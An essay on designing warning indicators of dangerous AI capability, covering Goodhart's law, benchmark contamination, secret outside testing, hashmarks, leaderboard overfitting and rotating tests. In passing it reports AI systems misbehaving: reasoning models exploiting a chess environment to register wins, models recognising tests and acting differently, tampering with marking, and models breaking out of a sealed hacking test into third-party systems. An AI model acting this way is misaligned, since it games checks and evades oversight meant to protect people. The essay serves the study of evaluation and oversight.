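# Choosing warning indicators of dangerous AI capability that nobody is optimizing

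## What makes a warning indicator informative, and how it stops being so

A warning indicator is a measurement that people watch because it should change before an AI system gains a dangerous capability or escapes human control. Most indicators are tests. A developer, a government institute or an outside evaluator gives a model a set of tasks, scores the results and compares the score with an alarm level. The result influences whether the developer trains a larger model, releases the current one or tightens security around it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out this role for testing when the practice was just beginning. By then, ARC Evals, which later became the evaluation nonprofit METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release to see whether they could escape their environment, earn money and run further AI systems.

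Developers also use tests to build and sell models. Once a developer works to raise a test score, the score can change without a matching change in the capability it is meant to measure, and a warning based on that score may be a false alarm or fail to appear when it should.

Indicators also differ in whether they should track a dangerous capability, a precursor to one, or a tendency to misbehave. A dangerous capability is something a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or giving workable instructions for a weapon. A precursor is an ability that is fairly harmless by itself but normally develops before a dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot navigate an unfamiliar codebase will not run a hacking campaign through one. A tendency to misbehave is a matter of how the model uses its abilities, such as whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that neither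 its developer nor its user gave it.

A test for the dangerous capability itself has the closest link to the danger but gives the least notice, because a positive result on the newest model means the capability has already arrived. Shevlane and colleagues partly address this by testing weaker models, from earlier training runs or from experiments on the way to a new model, and forecasting from the results. They concede that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, so tests on small models would miss them. Testing for precursor capabilities gives more notice, but it relies on an assumption about which capabilities lead to the dangerous one.

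Tendencies are the hardest to test. A model may say it does not object to being shut down, yet try to prevent a shutdown when it has a real chance. A single lie may also be peculiar to one test setting. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), existing studies of sabotage, deception and deliberate underperformance do not settle which combination of behaviours would mean a system is approaching loss of control. Its framework divides three factors, modelled on the conditions behind harmful human conduct, into 13 aspects that evaluators interpret together.

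### What a useful indicator needs

The time horizon is a widely watched indicator. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time human experts need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can complete, not how long the model can work unattended, since AI agents usually finish the same task several times faster than people.

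An indicator needs a link to the danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. These tasks are close to some dangers, such as automated hacking, and far from others, such as mass persuasion. Even within software, the link is looser than one would infer from the headline number, because AIs perform substantially worse when METR grades the work as a whole instead of by automatic checks. The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

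Lead time is the interval between the indicator crossing its alarm level and the danger arriving. It depends on the pace of progress as much as on the alarm level. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures for 2026, put the growth of time horizons at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. Suppose a danger arrives at a horizon of 100 hours and the alarm level is 10 hours. The warning would be about two years at the older pace and one year at the newer pace. These estimates are rough if Fithian is right that equal multiples are not equal steps.

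An indicator also has to register progress, which a test can't do if every model fails it or every model passes it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore ask for tests that span a wide range of difficulty. METR has had to keep extending the range of its tests. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but by May it was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

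Finally, an indicator needs to be free from targeting, which is any process that pushes a score up (or, for a test of misbehaviour, down) for its own sake, whether by training, selecting models or tuning. Small tests are easy to target. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most. It also noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a horizon of 59 minutes despite solving about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, because it solved none of those between two and four hours. A few more successes on those longer tasks could have raised the horizon considerably. The small number of tasks is not evidence that any developer tried to target them.

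### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the rule its general form.

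A small model shows the mechanism. Write

score = true ability + error

where error covers everything that moves the score other than ability: lucky guesses, leaked answers, quirks of marking, faults in the analysis. Real indicators have plenty of it. One of the main authors of the time horizon work wrote in an essay for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision, and in March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

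Suppose a model's score is the sum of its ability and an independent error, each following a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have variance 2, since the variances of independent quantities add. The covariance of ability with score is 1, because ability covaries with itself and not with the error. The best estimate of ability is the score multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance, which is half the score. A model selected for a score of 4 therefore has an expected ability of 2 and an expected error of 2. This is true even though the test is unbiased, meaning that the model's scores over many repetitions with fresh errors would average out to its true ability. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) presents this case with scores from medical trials.

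Noisier scores need a larger discount. If ability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 3, then scores have a variance of 10 and the best estimate of ability is a tenth of the score. A score of 10 therefore suggests an ability of 1. Neyman pools precise and noisy trials and finds that the top results come from the noisy ones. Likewise, AI models whose scores contain a lot of error take many of the top places in a ranking.

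A higher score still means a higher expected ability here, so anyone who knew the size of the error could correct for it. If someone takes scores at face value and sets an alarm at 4, it will go off early, which is a nuisance, and perhaps worse if people stop responding after a few false alarms. Tests of misbehaviour err in the more dangerous direction, because the developer prefers the version with the lowest score. By the same arithmetic, a model chosen for a score of −4 has an expected tendency to misbehave of −2, which is higher than its score suggests.

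All this depends on a normal distribution, under which large errors quickly become rare. Of the draws that exceed 4 standard deviations, fewer than one in a hundred exceed 5, so a very high score most likely comes from a fair amount of ability together with a fair amount of luck. Some errors are instead "heavy-tailed", meaning that enormous ones are merely uncommon. A very high score then most likely comes from ordinary ability and one enormous error. For example, a model that exploits a bug in the marking program can get full marks with no ability. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register wins.

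Maier and colleagues sort the outcomes by whether ability or error has the thicker tail, drawing on proofs in El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If ability has the thicker tail, hard selection keeps finding abler models. As the error's tail thickens, the correlation between score and ability among the top scorers falls towards zero, and further selection is useless. With a still thicker tail, the correlation can turn negative, so pushing the score higher lowers expected ability. If ability and error are independent, expected ability can fall no lower than the average of the whole pool. It can fall below that only if the two are negatively related, as when effort spent on a test's quirks reduces the effort spent on the skill. Majka and El-Mhamdi, who did not assume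 independence, found that dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome when both tails are light.

The proofs cover particular families of distributions, and nobody knows the distribution of errors on a real test. Maier and colleagues conclude that no one can locate the breaking point in advance. They are writing about training objectives, and they demand a limit on how hard developers optimize general-purpose AI. The narrower consequence for indicators is that nobody can tell from the score alone whether selection is helping or hurting, because the score keeps climbing either way. A second measurement can show which is happening if its errors are unrelated to those in the score and it played no part in the selection. This is also the reason to use a misbehaviour detector to check a model and not to train it.

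### Unintended routes to a higher score

Any of this can happen without a developer intending to cheat. Most simply, programs that gather training data from the public web also pick up test questions. Contamination is the general name for questions, answers or close copies reaching a model before or during a test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five types and argue that keeping a test private prevents only one, the leak of the items themselves. A secret medical test written from published case reports is still exposed, because the model has trained on the reports. A question that asks for a prediction is also exposed if the outcome became known before the model's training ended.

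Training on similar tasks also makes a test less informative, but the effect is harder to notice. The test items are new and secret, but the model has practised so many like them that it can skip the reasoning the test is meant to require. Models that score highly on new word problems often fail once someone changes the names and numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

Choosing models by their test scores can inflate the reported score even if the test has not leaked. Suppose a developer has ten equally able versions of a model, and the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 1.5 points above its true ability, and the developer will announce that one. Landgrebe and Smith cite an audit of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers, which found that some providers had privately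 tried many variants and published only the best. Shevlane and colleagues describe a weaker form of the same pressure in safety testing. Even if nobody trains on the tests, abandoning every model that fails them may lead the field to favour training methods whose models merely look safe.

Agents with tools can also find answers during the test. The fix for a software bug may be in the project's version history, or a web search may turn up the whole benchmark. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of the sealed test environment and into third-party systems. Accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Because this kind of contamination happens during a particular run, the makers of a benchmark cannot rule it out in advance.

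A model can also change its score even if no answers have leaked, by tampering with the marking or by recognising the test and acting differently. Angulo and colleagues leave both out of their taxonomy because neither involves information about the answers.

| Route | Type in the taxonomy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Direct | Keep the test private; remove copies from the data |
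| Source documents in the training data | Derivative | Control the sources; write items that combine several |
| Outcome known before training ended | Temporal | Ask about matters still unresolved at that date |
| Training on similar tasks | Distributional | Alter the items or generate new ones |
| Answers found during the test | Acquired | Isolate and clean the environment; read transcripts; monitor the boundary |
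| Choosing models by score | None | Check with a test that played no part in the choice |
| Tampering with the marking | None | Better scorer design |
| Recognising the test | None | No settled remedy |

The argument against relying on secrecy rests on classifying the types of contamination. Angulo and colleagues do not measure how much each type adds to scores, and the type that secrecy prevents could still add the most. Their audit does show how little evaluators disclose. Of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluation reports, 5% gave a full account of direct contamination and none addressed all five types. Only 13% fully reported the effort that went into getting the model to perform, which matters because a low score may reflect a poor set-up rather than a weak model. The two outside coders who applied the scheme often disagreed on whether the acquired type was relevant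 to a document, so the categories are evidently hard to apply consistently.

### Why developers push some scores and not others

Developers work harder to raise some scores than others. Landgrebe and Smith observe that developers release new models with a table of benchmark results, and customers who cannot inspect a model have little else to judge it by. A few more points on a coding test in that table help sell a coding assistant, while the same gain on a test that no customer reads takes staff and computing time and earns nothing.

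Some scores are also easier to raise than others. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method for the gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

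Training models to serve customers often raises real ability, so a higher coding score can reflect a real improvement, but the score becomes a weaker sign of other abilities. Before developers trained models specifically for coding, a good score was probably also a rough sign of planning and judgment. After heavy training on code that can be checked, it mainly indicates skill at writing that kind of code. Models will then reach a warning threshold calibrated on older models too early for dangers that depend on judgment. The threshold may still be about right for hacking, which requires largely the same skills that customers pay for.

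## The case for secret tests held by outsiders

A developer can't train on questions it has never seen, and it can't patch a particular failure if it doesn't know what the model failed. The short essay *Closed-Source Evaluations* bases a policy on these two facts. It is mainly about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and argues that a tool for detecting deception stops working once developers train models against it. It therefore proposes that trustworthy evaluators buy up such tools and use them only as tripwires on the most advanced models, telling the developer that a model had failed but not what it had failed.

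Outsiders could keep the test for any warning indicator secret and tell the developer only whether the model passed. Normally, a developer can see the bad behaviour behind a failed test, train it away and run the test again. When the model then passes, nobody knows whether the underlying problem is gone or only the part the test could detect. A developer who hears only "fail" has to search more widely for the fault. According to the essay, this should give developers a reason to anticipate failures instead of waiting to learn from them. Evaluators would also find out how well their tools predict behaviour in models that weren't trained against them.

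Reporting only a pass or fail loses some of the warning, though, because it hides how close a model came to the alarm level and whether scores have been climbing over several models. The evaluator could keep the full scores and share the trend with a regulator, but someone has to be willing to act on a warning whose grounds the developer cannot inspect. Under the essay's plan, evaluators would ideally have the power to block a release, and until then they would rely on a record of correct warnings. Such a record is hard to build for dangers that have not happened yet. One commenter also doubted that evaluators could risk simply announcing that a leading developer's model had failed, unless a regulator with real powers backed them.

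### What each side needs to hide

Secret testing is hard to arrange because developers have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict formally. P(M) and P(E) are what the model's owner and the evaluator each want to keep private, and R(M) and R(E) are what each requires from the other. A mutual privacy problem exists when P(M) overlaps with R(E) and P(E) overlaps with R(M), so that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

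The developer wants to protect the model's architecture, training methods, data and weights (the numbers produced by training, which would let anyone with a copy run the model). The evaluator needs access to some of this. It may need a version without safeguards, because refusals reveal little about what the model can do. The evaluator also needs to know that it tested the version customers will get, since a developer could submit one version and sell another.

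The evaluator, in turn, wants to hide its questions and perhaps its methods. The developer doesn't directly need the questions, but it does need to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling sensitive access securely. It could check by watching the evaluator work, but that would expose the questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, most proposals for secure outside testing protect the developer and overlook the evaluator's need for secrecy.

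Supporters of secret test methods cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's cars recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. Volkswagen might not have been able to recognise the test so precisely if the procedure had not been published. An AI developer usually would not need such software, because the developer knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the system throughout.

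### Where the test can run

Most outside evaluators reach a commercial model through an interface on the developer's servers. This protects the weights but sends every test question to the developer. Withholding the correct answers gives some protection, though the developer can pay experts to answer the questions. Test data can also leak by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because the researchers used access routes that did not rule out training on their conversations. The possible leaks covered about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks.

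Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what a customer sends. Bucknall and colleagues find it unclear whether developers apply this promise to outside evaluations, or whether anyone could verify that they keep it. They knew of no cryptographic method that would prove an interface's operator was not logging the questions. An evaluator who uses the interface therefore relies on a contract. That may be enough if the developer fears a lawsuit, but it protects the questions less than never sending them to the developer.

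If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can download them and run the test on its own machines, without sending the questions to anyone. But by then everyone else can download the weights too, so an alarming result comes too late to stop the release. Testing this way gives a useful warning only if the developer shares the weights with the evaluator before release, or if the result bears on a stronger model still to come.

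A third party trusted by both the developer and the test's owner could receive the model and the questions, run the test, report the score and delete everything. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to hand over its most valuable asset, and the largest models may not run easily on anyone else's equipment. An inspector could instead supervise the test inside the developer's data centre, but would then have to make sure that nobody there could read the logs.

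Secure hardware replaces some of this trust in people with trust in a chip. A "trusted execution environment" is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the test, both with the environment's public key. The environment decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the result. This adds little time. Rajore and colleagues found that Llama2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 0.0530 seconds per item on an ordinary graphics processor and 0.0535 seconds on one in secure mode. BERT, a much smaller model, took about 18% longer in secure mode, a difference of less than a millisecond.

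In their experiment, each model ran on a single processor and answered or classified short texts. Many tests for dangerous abilities give an agent tools and hours to work, often with access to other machines, and each connection is another way for information to leak. An earlier demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Even if nothing leaks, a separate check is needed to confirm that the model tested is the one the developer will release.

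The most demanding option is secure multi-party computation, in which the two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and work out the score together without either revealing its input. Nobody has to trust a third party or a chip maker. In tests by Rajore and colleagues, Llama2-7B took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as in the ordinary set-up, and the full test of 5,153 items required about 199 terabytes of communication, compared with 26 gigabytes. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, which is true for short questions to a small model, but a large agent that reads and writes for hours would need far more time and communication. Both sides must also know the model's architecture, and the most efficient versions assume that both follow the protocol honestly.

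### Publishing the questions and hiding the answers

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) worries that a public test on bioterrorism with an answer key would be a handbook, but that forcing every developer into closed testing might stifle development and erode trust. Bricman's solution borrows from the way websites store passwords. A cryptographic hash function turns a text into a string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can work back from the string to the text. A website can therefore store only the hash of a password and check each login against it.

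To make a hashmark, each expert writes questions and answers, then hashes each answer together with its question. Including the question prevents an attacker from reusing one precomputed table of hashed answers across the whole test. A coordinator sends the questions without their answers to the other experts, who answer those they feel sure of and hash their answers in the same way. The coordinator drops any question that drew too few answers or on which the hashes disagree, which doesn't require seeing the answers, and publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and looking for matches.

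The method needs answers with exactly one correct form, because changing a single character changes the whole hash. The standard name of a chemical would work, but a paragraph on how to make it would not. This rules out most questions about planning or judgment. The answers must also be hard to guess, because an attacker could find the answer to a yes-or-no question by hashing only two words.

Bricman slows guessing by using a hash function set to take one processor core about a minute per guess. An attacker with a list of 10,000 plausible chemicals would then need about a week on one core, but less than two hours on a hundred. A language model that ranks the likeliest candidates first could cut the time further. The hash therefore protects obscure answers against casual attackers, but much less against a well-funded group with a decent shortlist.

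The questions can also be hazardous, because readers can infer from a set of questions about one route to a weapon that experts worry about that route. Bricman quotes a report that al-Qaeda took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make. Adding harmless questions as decoys would help hide the sensitive ones, but it would make the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are dangerous, a model could in principle score 90% without answering any of them correctly, or 10% by answering all of them and nothing else correctly.

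A hashmark keeps dangerous answers from the public, but the developer can still read every question, train on the subject and check its progress against the hashes, which further weakens the hashmark as a warning indicator. The protocol also doesn't stop a developer from reporting a falsely low score, or a model from withholding what it knows. Bricman accepts that for now it serves only people who sincerely want to know what their own models can do.

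### How repeated scoring wears a test out

Even when a test's items are kept perfectly secret, each score the evaluator reports reveals a little about them. A developer who uses those scores to decide what to try next gradually fits the model to those particular items.

Testing many models once each is the milder problem. The best model's score will be partly due to luck, but the evaluator can allow for this if the developer fixes its list of submissions in advance. With n items and k submissions, the chance that any measured score differs by more than ε from the true score (the average over all the items the evaluator might have drawn) is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). This bound grows in proportion to the number of submissions but shrinks exponentially as the number of items increases.

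The formula fails if the developer chooses each submission after seeing earlier scores, because later submissions then depend on the test's items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. Their imaginary analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined the best 500. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set but 50% on fresh data.

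*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that does this on purpose. If a test has 500 yes-or-no items and a developer is allowed 100 scored submissions, the developer can submit 100 sets of random answers, keep those that score at least 50%, and build a final set by majority vote among them. The developer doesn't need to see the questions, since a program can derive a random-looking answer from the text of each question it receives.

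The standard deviation of a random submission's score is √(0.25/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Submissions that score above 50% are right on about 51.8% of items on average. Because their errors are independent, a majority vote among 50 of them scores higher than they do on average. Reversing the low scorers' answers and including them in the vote raises the score further. The true ability in every case below is 50%.

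| What the developer does | Expected score after 100 submissions | After 400 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the best random submission | 56% | 57% |
| Takes a vote among the above-average ones | 60% | 69% |
| Also reverses and includes the low scorers | 64% | 76% |

Picking the best of many submissions soon adds little to the score, whereas the gain from combining submissions by vote grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. The same method can lower a score, which is what a developer would want on a test for a dangerous ability.

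Both papers propose limiting what each score reveals. Thresholdout, the algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, needs a public set of items as well as the secret one. When the developer submits a model, the evaluator compares its scores on the two sets. If they are close, the evaluator repeats the public score, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator reports the secret score with a little random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the evaluator stops answering. The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold so that the developer can't find the exact boundary.

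The noise keeps any single item from having much influence on the scores the developer receives, a property called differential privacy. To keep all m reported scores within τ of the truth, with a budget of B, the number of items must grow with log(m)/τ² times roughly the square root of B. A developer can therefore ask a huge number of questions as long as it rarely overfits to the public set.

The Ladder needs no public set. The evaluator announces a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old best. The developer therefore can't tell which random submissions did slightly better than average and are worth keeping. Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test examples, the error in the best score is at most of the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n. Under their attack,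 a leaderboard that gives exact scores has an error of at least the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n).

But these guarantees are of little use for a test of 500 items. If I put n = 500 and k = 100 into the Ladder's full formula and choose the best margin, I can be 95% confident only that the best score is within about 42 points of the truth. Getting that down to 10 points takes about 34,000 items. The constants in the Thresholdout proof are worse, so the same accuracy would take about 1.4 million items even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, and looser settings did prevent overfitting in their experiment. The Ladder also worked when Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 items.

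Reporting only pass or fail works much better on a small test. Suppose the evaluator stops at the first pass. Until then the developer has heard only "fail", so it could have planned all its submissions in advance. The formula for one-off testing therefore applies. With 500 items and 100 attempts, all the measured scores will be within about 9 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, compared with 6 points for a single attempt. The evaluator can set the pass mark to allow for the difference. This is a better argument for the rule in *Closed-Source Evaluations* than the essay gives, although it holds only while the developer cannot see the questions. The procedure is a special case of a second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, which answers many yes-or-no questions safely as long as few of the answers are revealing.

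All this concerns the worst case, and ordinary reuse may do far less harm. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder would have produced almost the same ranking. They suggest that people who check only whether a new attempt clearly beats their last one are in effect already following the Ladder. But the contest's public leaderboard used 3,600 items, and many tests of dangerous abilities have far fewer.

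An evaluator also has to know who is behind each submission. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. An AI developer could get the effect of multiple accounts by submitting versions through partners or under different names, so the limit on submissions should cover everything from the same developer.

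### ARC Prize and FrontierMath

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of abstract reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, has one of the more fully documented systems for keeping test items secret. The puzzles don't measure a danger, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities also have to keep their items secret. The foundation publishes one set of tasks. It tests commercial models on a second, "semi-private" set through the developers' interfaces, under agreements that the developers will not retain the data, though it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak. It reserves a third, fully private set for a competition in which contestants submit programs that run without internet access. The leading commercial models, for which a trustworthy test matters most, are therefore never tested on the best-protected tasks.

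ARC Prize tells developers not to use its tests as a development tool, which limits adaptive reuse. It replaces the benchmark roughly every year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that, on the first version, the winner of a 2020 contest scored 39% on public tasks and 17% on semi-private ones, while GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. But the public tasks in that version were easier, so part of the gap would exist even without overfitting. The check works better on ARC-AGI-2, whose sets are closely matched in difficulty. For that version, ARC Prize accepts an outside entry's score only if the two results are within 3 points.

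*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that in June 2026 ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because the company required data retention. The foundation offered to publish scores if it could test the model without handing over the questions. It later gave a figure of around 20% on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, according to The Decoder. Evaluators who depend on voluntary access can protect their questions by refusing to run the test, but the public then has no independent score, at least for a while. If the test were a warning indicator, the score would be missing just when a new model had come out.

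The public misunderstood who had access to the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% on it when the model was unveiled, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). A contractor for Epoch AI complained that mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known about the funding. Readers had reason to be surprised, because a news article quoted in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* said that the problems were kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

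Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI was still finishing this holdout set, and OpenAI was to receive its questions but not its solutions, although Epoch AI's associate director had called the set "unseen" by OpenAI. Epoch AI admitted that it should have told contributors more, and said its contract had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

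Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, and o3's score may reflect real ability. A 50-problem holdout is also too small to settle the question well. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, it would have to score about 12% or less on an equally hard holdout for the gap to be clearly more than chance. The holdout would therefore detect a model that had memorised most of its answers, but not one with a modest unfair advantage.

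Governments could give evaluators the bargaining power they lack. Bucknall and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models. The second draft of the accompanying Code of Practice also included external evaluation. However, a right to test does not guarantee that the questions stay secret, because a developer could comply while reading every question on its own servers. Britain's AI Safety Institute has worked with government experts to test for the abilities that matter most to national security. Keeping those tests secret prevents developers from seeing the questions and also protects the public from any dangerous information in them.

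### Whether anyone can check a secret test

A hidden test may contain wrong answers, ambiguous questions or a bias towards one developer's products, and only those with access to the test can see these flaws. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that private testing by a trusted party makes independent verification harder. This problem is more serious for a warning than for a ranking, because a developer that has to delay a valuable product will want to know that the test is sound, and so might a court.

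Publishing a sample of the items helps people judge the test's style and quality only if the sample resembles the rest, and an evaluator who picks it by hand may choose the best items. Rajore and colleagues propose instead that an auditor choose items at random. If fewer than 95% of the items are sound, the chance that 100 random picks will all be sound is at most 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. For a test of 500 items, the auditor would see a fifth of the test. If the auditor checked only 59 items and all were sound, that would still give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the test is sound.

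A dishonest evaluator could show the auditor a good test and use a different one on the models. To prevent this, the evaluator first publishes a cryptographic commitment to every item, which hides the item and prevents anyone from changing it. The auditor then picks items at random for the evaluator to reveal and checks them against the commitments. During the evaluation, secure hardware or a cryptographic proof can confirm that the same items are in use. These checks address faulty items but not a biased selection of items. A test of hacking ability could contain only correct questions and still miss the kind of hacking that matters, and an auditor would have to see most of the test to notice.

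Releasing the whole test after it is retired allows a fuller check, and earlier commitments would prove that the evaluator had not altered it. But the check comes late. A developer that held back a model for a year because of a faulty test would learn what went wrong only after losing that time. Later release suits tests that the evaluator replaces anyway, and it can't be used when the questions are themselves dangerous.

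Al-Lawati and colleagues would avoid the choice by publishing questions in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The evaluator would run each question partway through a reference model and release only the internal numbers needed to finish the run, along with the answer in plain text. Other models would use a translated version of the numbers. I doubt the scheme works as described. The numbers from the model's first layer depend on little more than the individual words, so anyone with the reference model could look them up and recover the question, unless the evaluator disguised the numbers. A developer could also train a model to give the published answer whenever it received those numbers.

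Much of the accountability people want is possible without seeing the test questions. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, its donors and its rules on conflicts of interest, and an outside academic panel reviews its methods. In the FrontierMath dispute, the damage came from secrecy about the funding and about who had access, and this secrecy did not protect the test from contamination. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that the degree of secrecy should depend on the subject. They would hide more of the methods than ARC Prize does, since a developer who knows the exact metric can tune a model to it. That is sometimes true, but hidden methods are much harder to criticise than hidden questions.

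Secrecy can also weaken the test. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. An evaluator working alone may fail to draw out a dangerous ability and wrongly report that the model lacks it. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some rediscovery of what the developer already knows. For a warning indicator, independence also carries the risk of a missed alarm, so the evaluator needs enough time and skill to make up for the help it turns down.

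## The case for rotating and freshly generated tests

Keeping a test secret usually only delays its exposure. Each evaluation exposes the questions to more people and computers, and once a few items leak, people copy them into code repositories, forum threads and new datasets. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that a model can be exposed indirectly even to a restricted benchmark, for instance by training on another model's outputs. Supporters of rotating tests accept that items will leak and try to replace them before they do. An item is safe as long as evaluators use it before any model they test could have trained on it.

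Evaluators can keep tests fresh by using only questions that appeared after a model's training cutoff, writing a private set and publishing it after one round, or generating new questions for each evaluation.

### Questions newer than the model

Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected programming problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and tagged each with its release date. They score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff, or after the model's own release if the developer has not published a cutoff. The dates also help detect contamination, because a model that saw the older problems in training should do worse on the newer ones.

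Mistral's coding model Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Leaked LeetCode problems are a likelier cause of this drop than harder problems, because GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change over the same months, and scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady for all models. The size of the drop is less certain, since the collection has only about 18 LeetCode problems a month.

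*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to six categories, including mathematics, reasoning and data analysis. Many of its questions come from recent contests, news articles, film synopses and research abstracts, and a program can check every answer. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest, so the whole test is new after about six months. New questions stay private for a month.

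This design takes little work because other people write most of the source material, but it relies on developers to report their training cutoffs accurately and on someone to keep collecting new material. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still used a LiveCodeBench release of 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025, so none of them is new to a model whose training data runs past that month. The design also needs a steady supply of suitable questions. Newly disclosed software flaws might provide one for tests of hacking, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for weapons.

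### A set that expires after one use

ArxivRoll makes its questions from new papers on arXiv, where scientists share work before formal publication. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, modelled it on the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once. About every six months, a program takes passages from recent papers in eight fields, drops those full of formulas or tables, and turns the rest into multiple-choice questions. These ask the model to identify the original order of shuffled sentences ("sequencing"), which missing sentence belongs in which gap ("cloze"), or which passage comes next ("prediction"). After testing the models, the evaluators publish the questions so outsiders can check them, and mark the set as expired.

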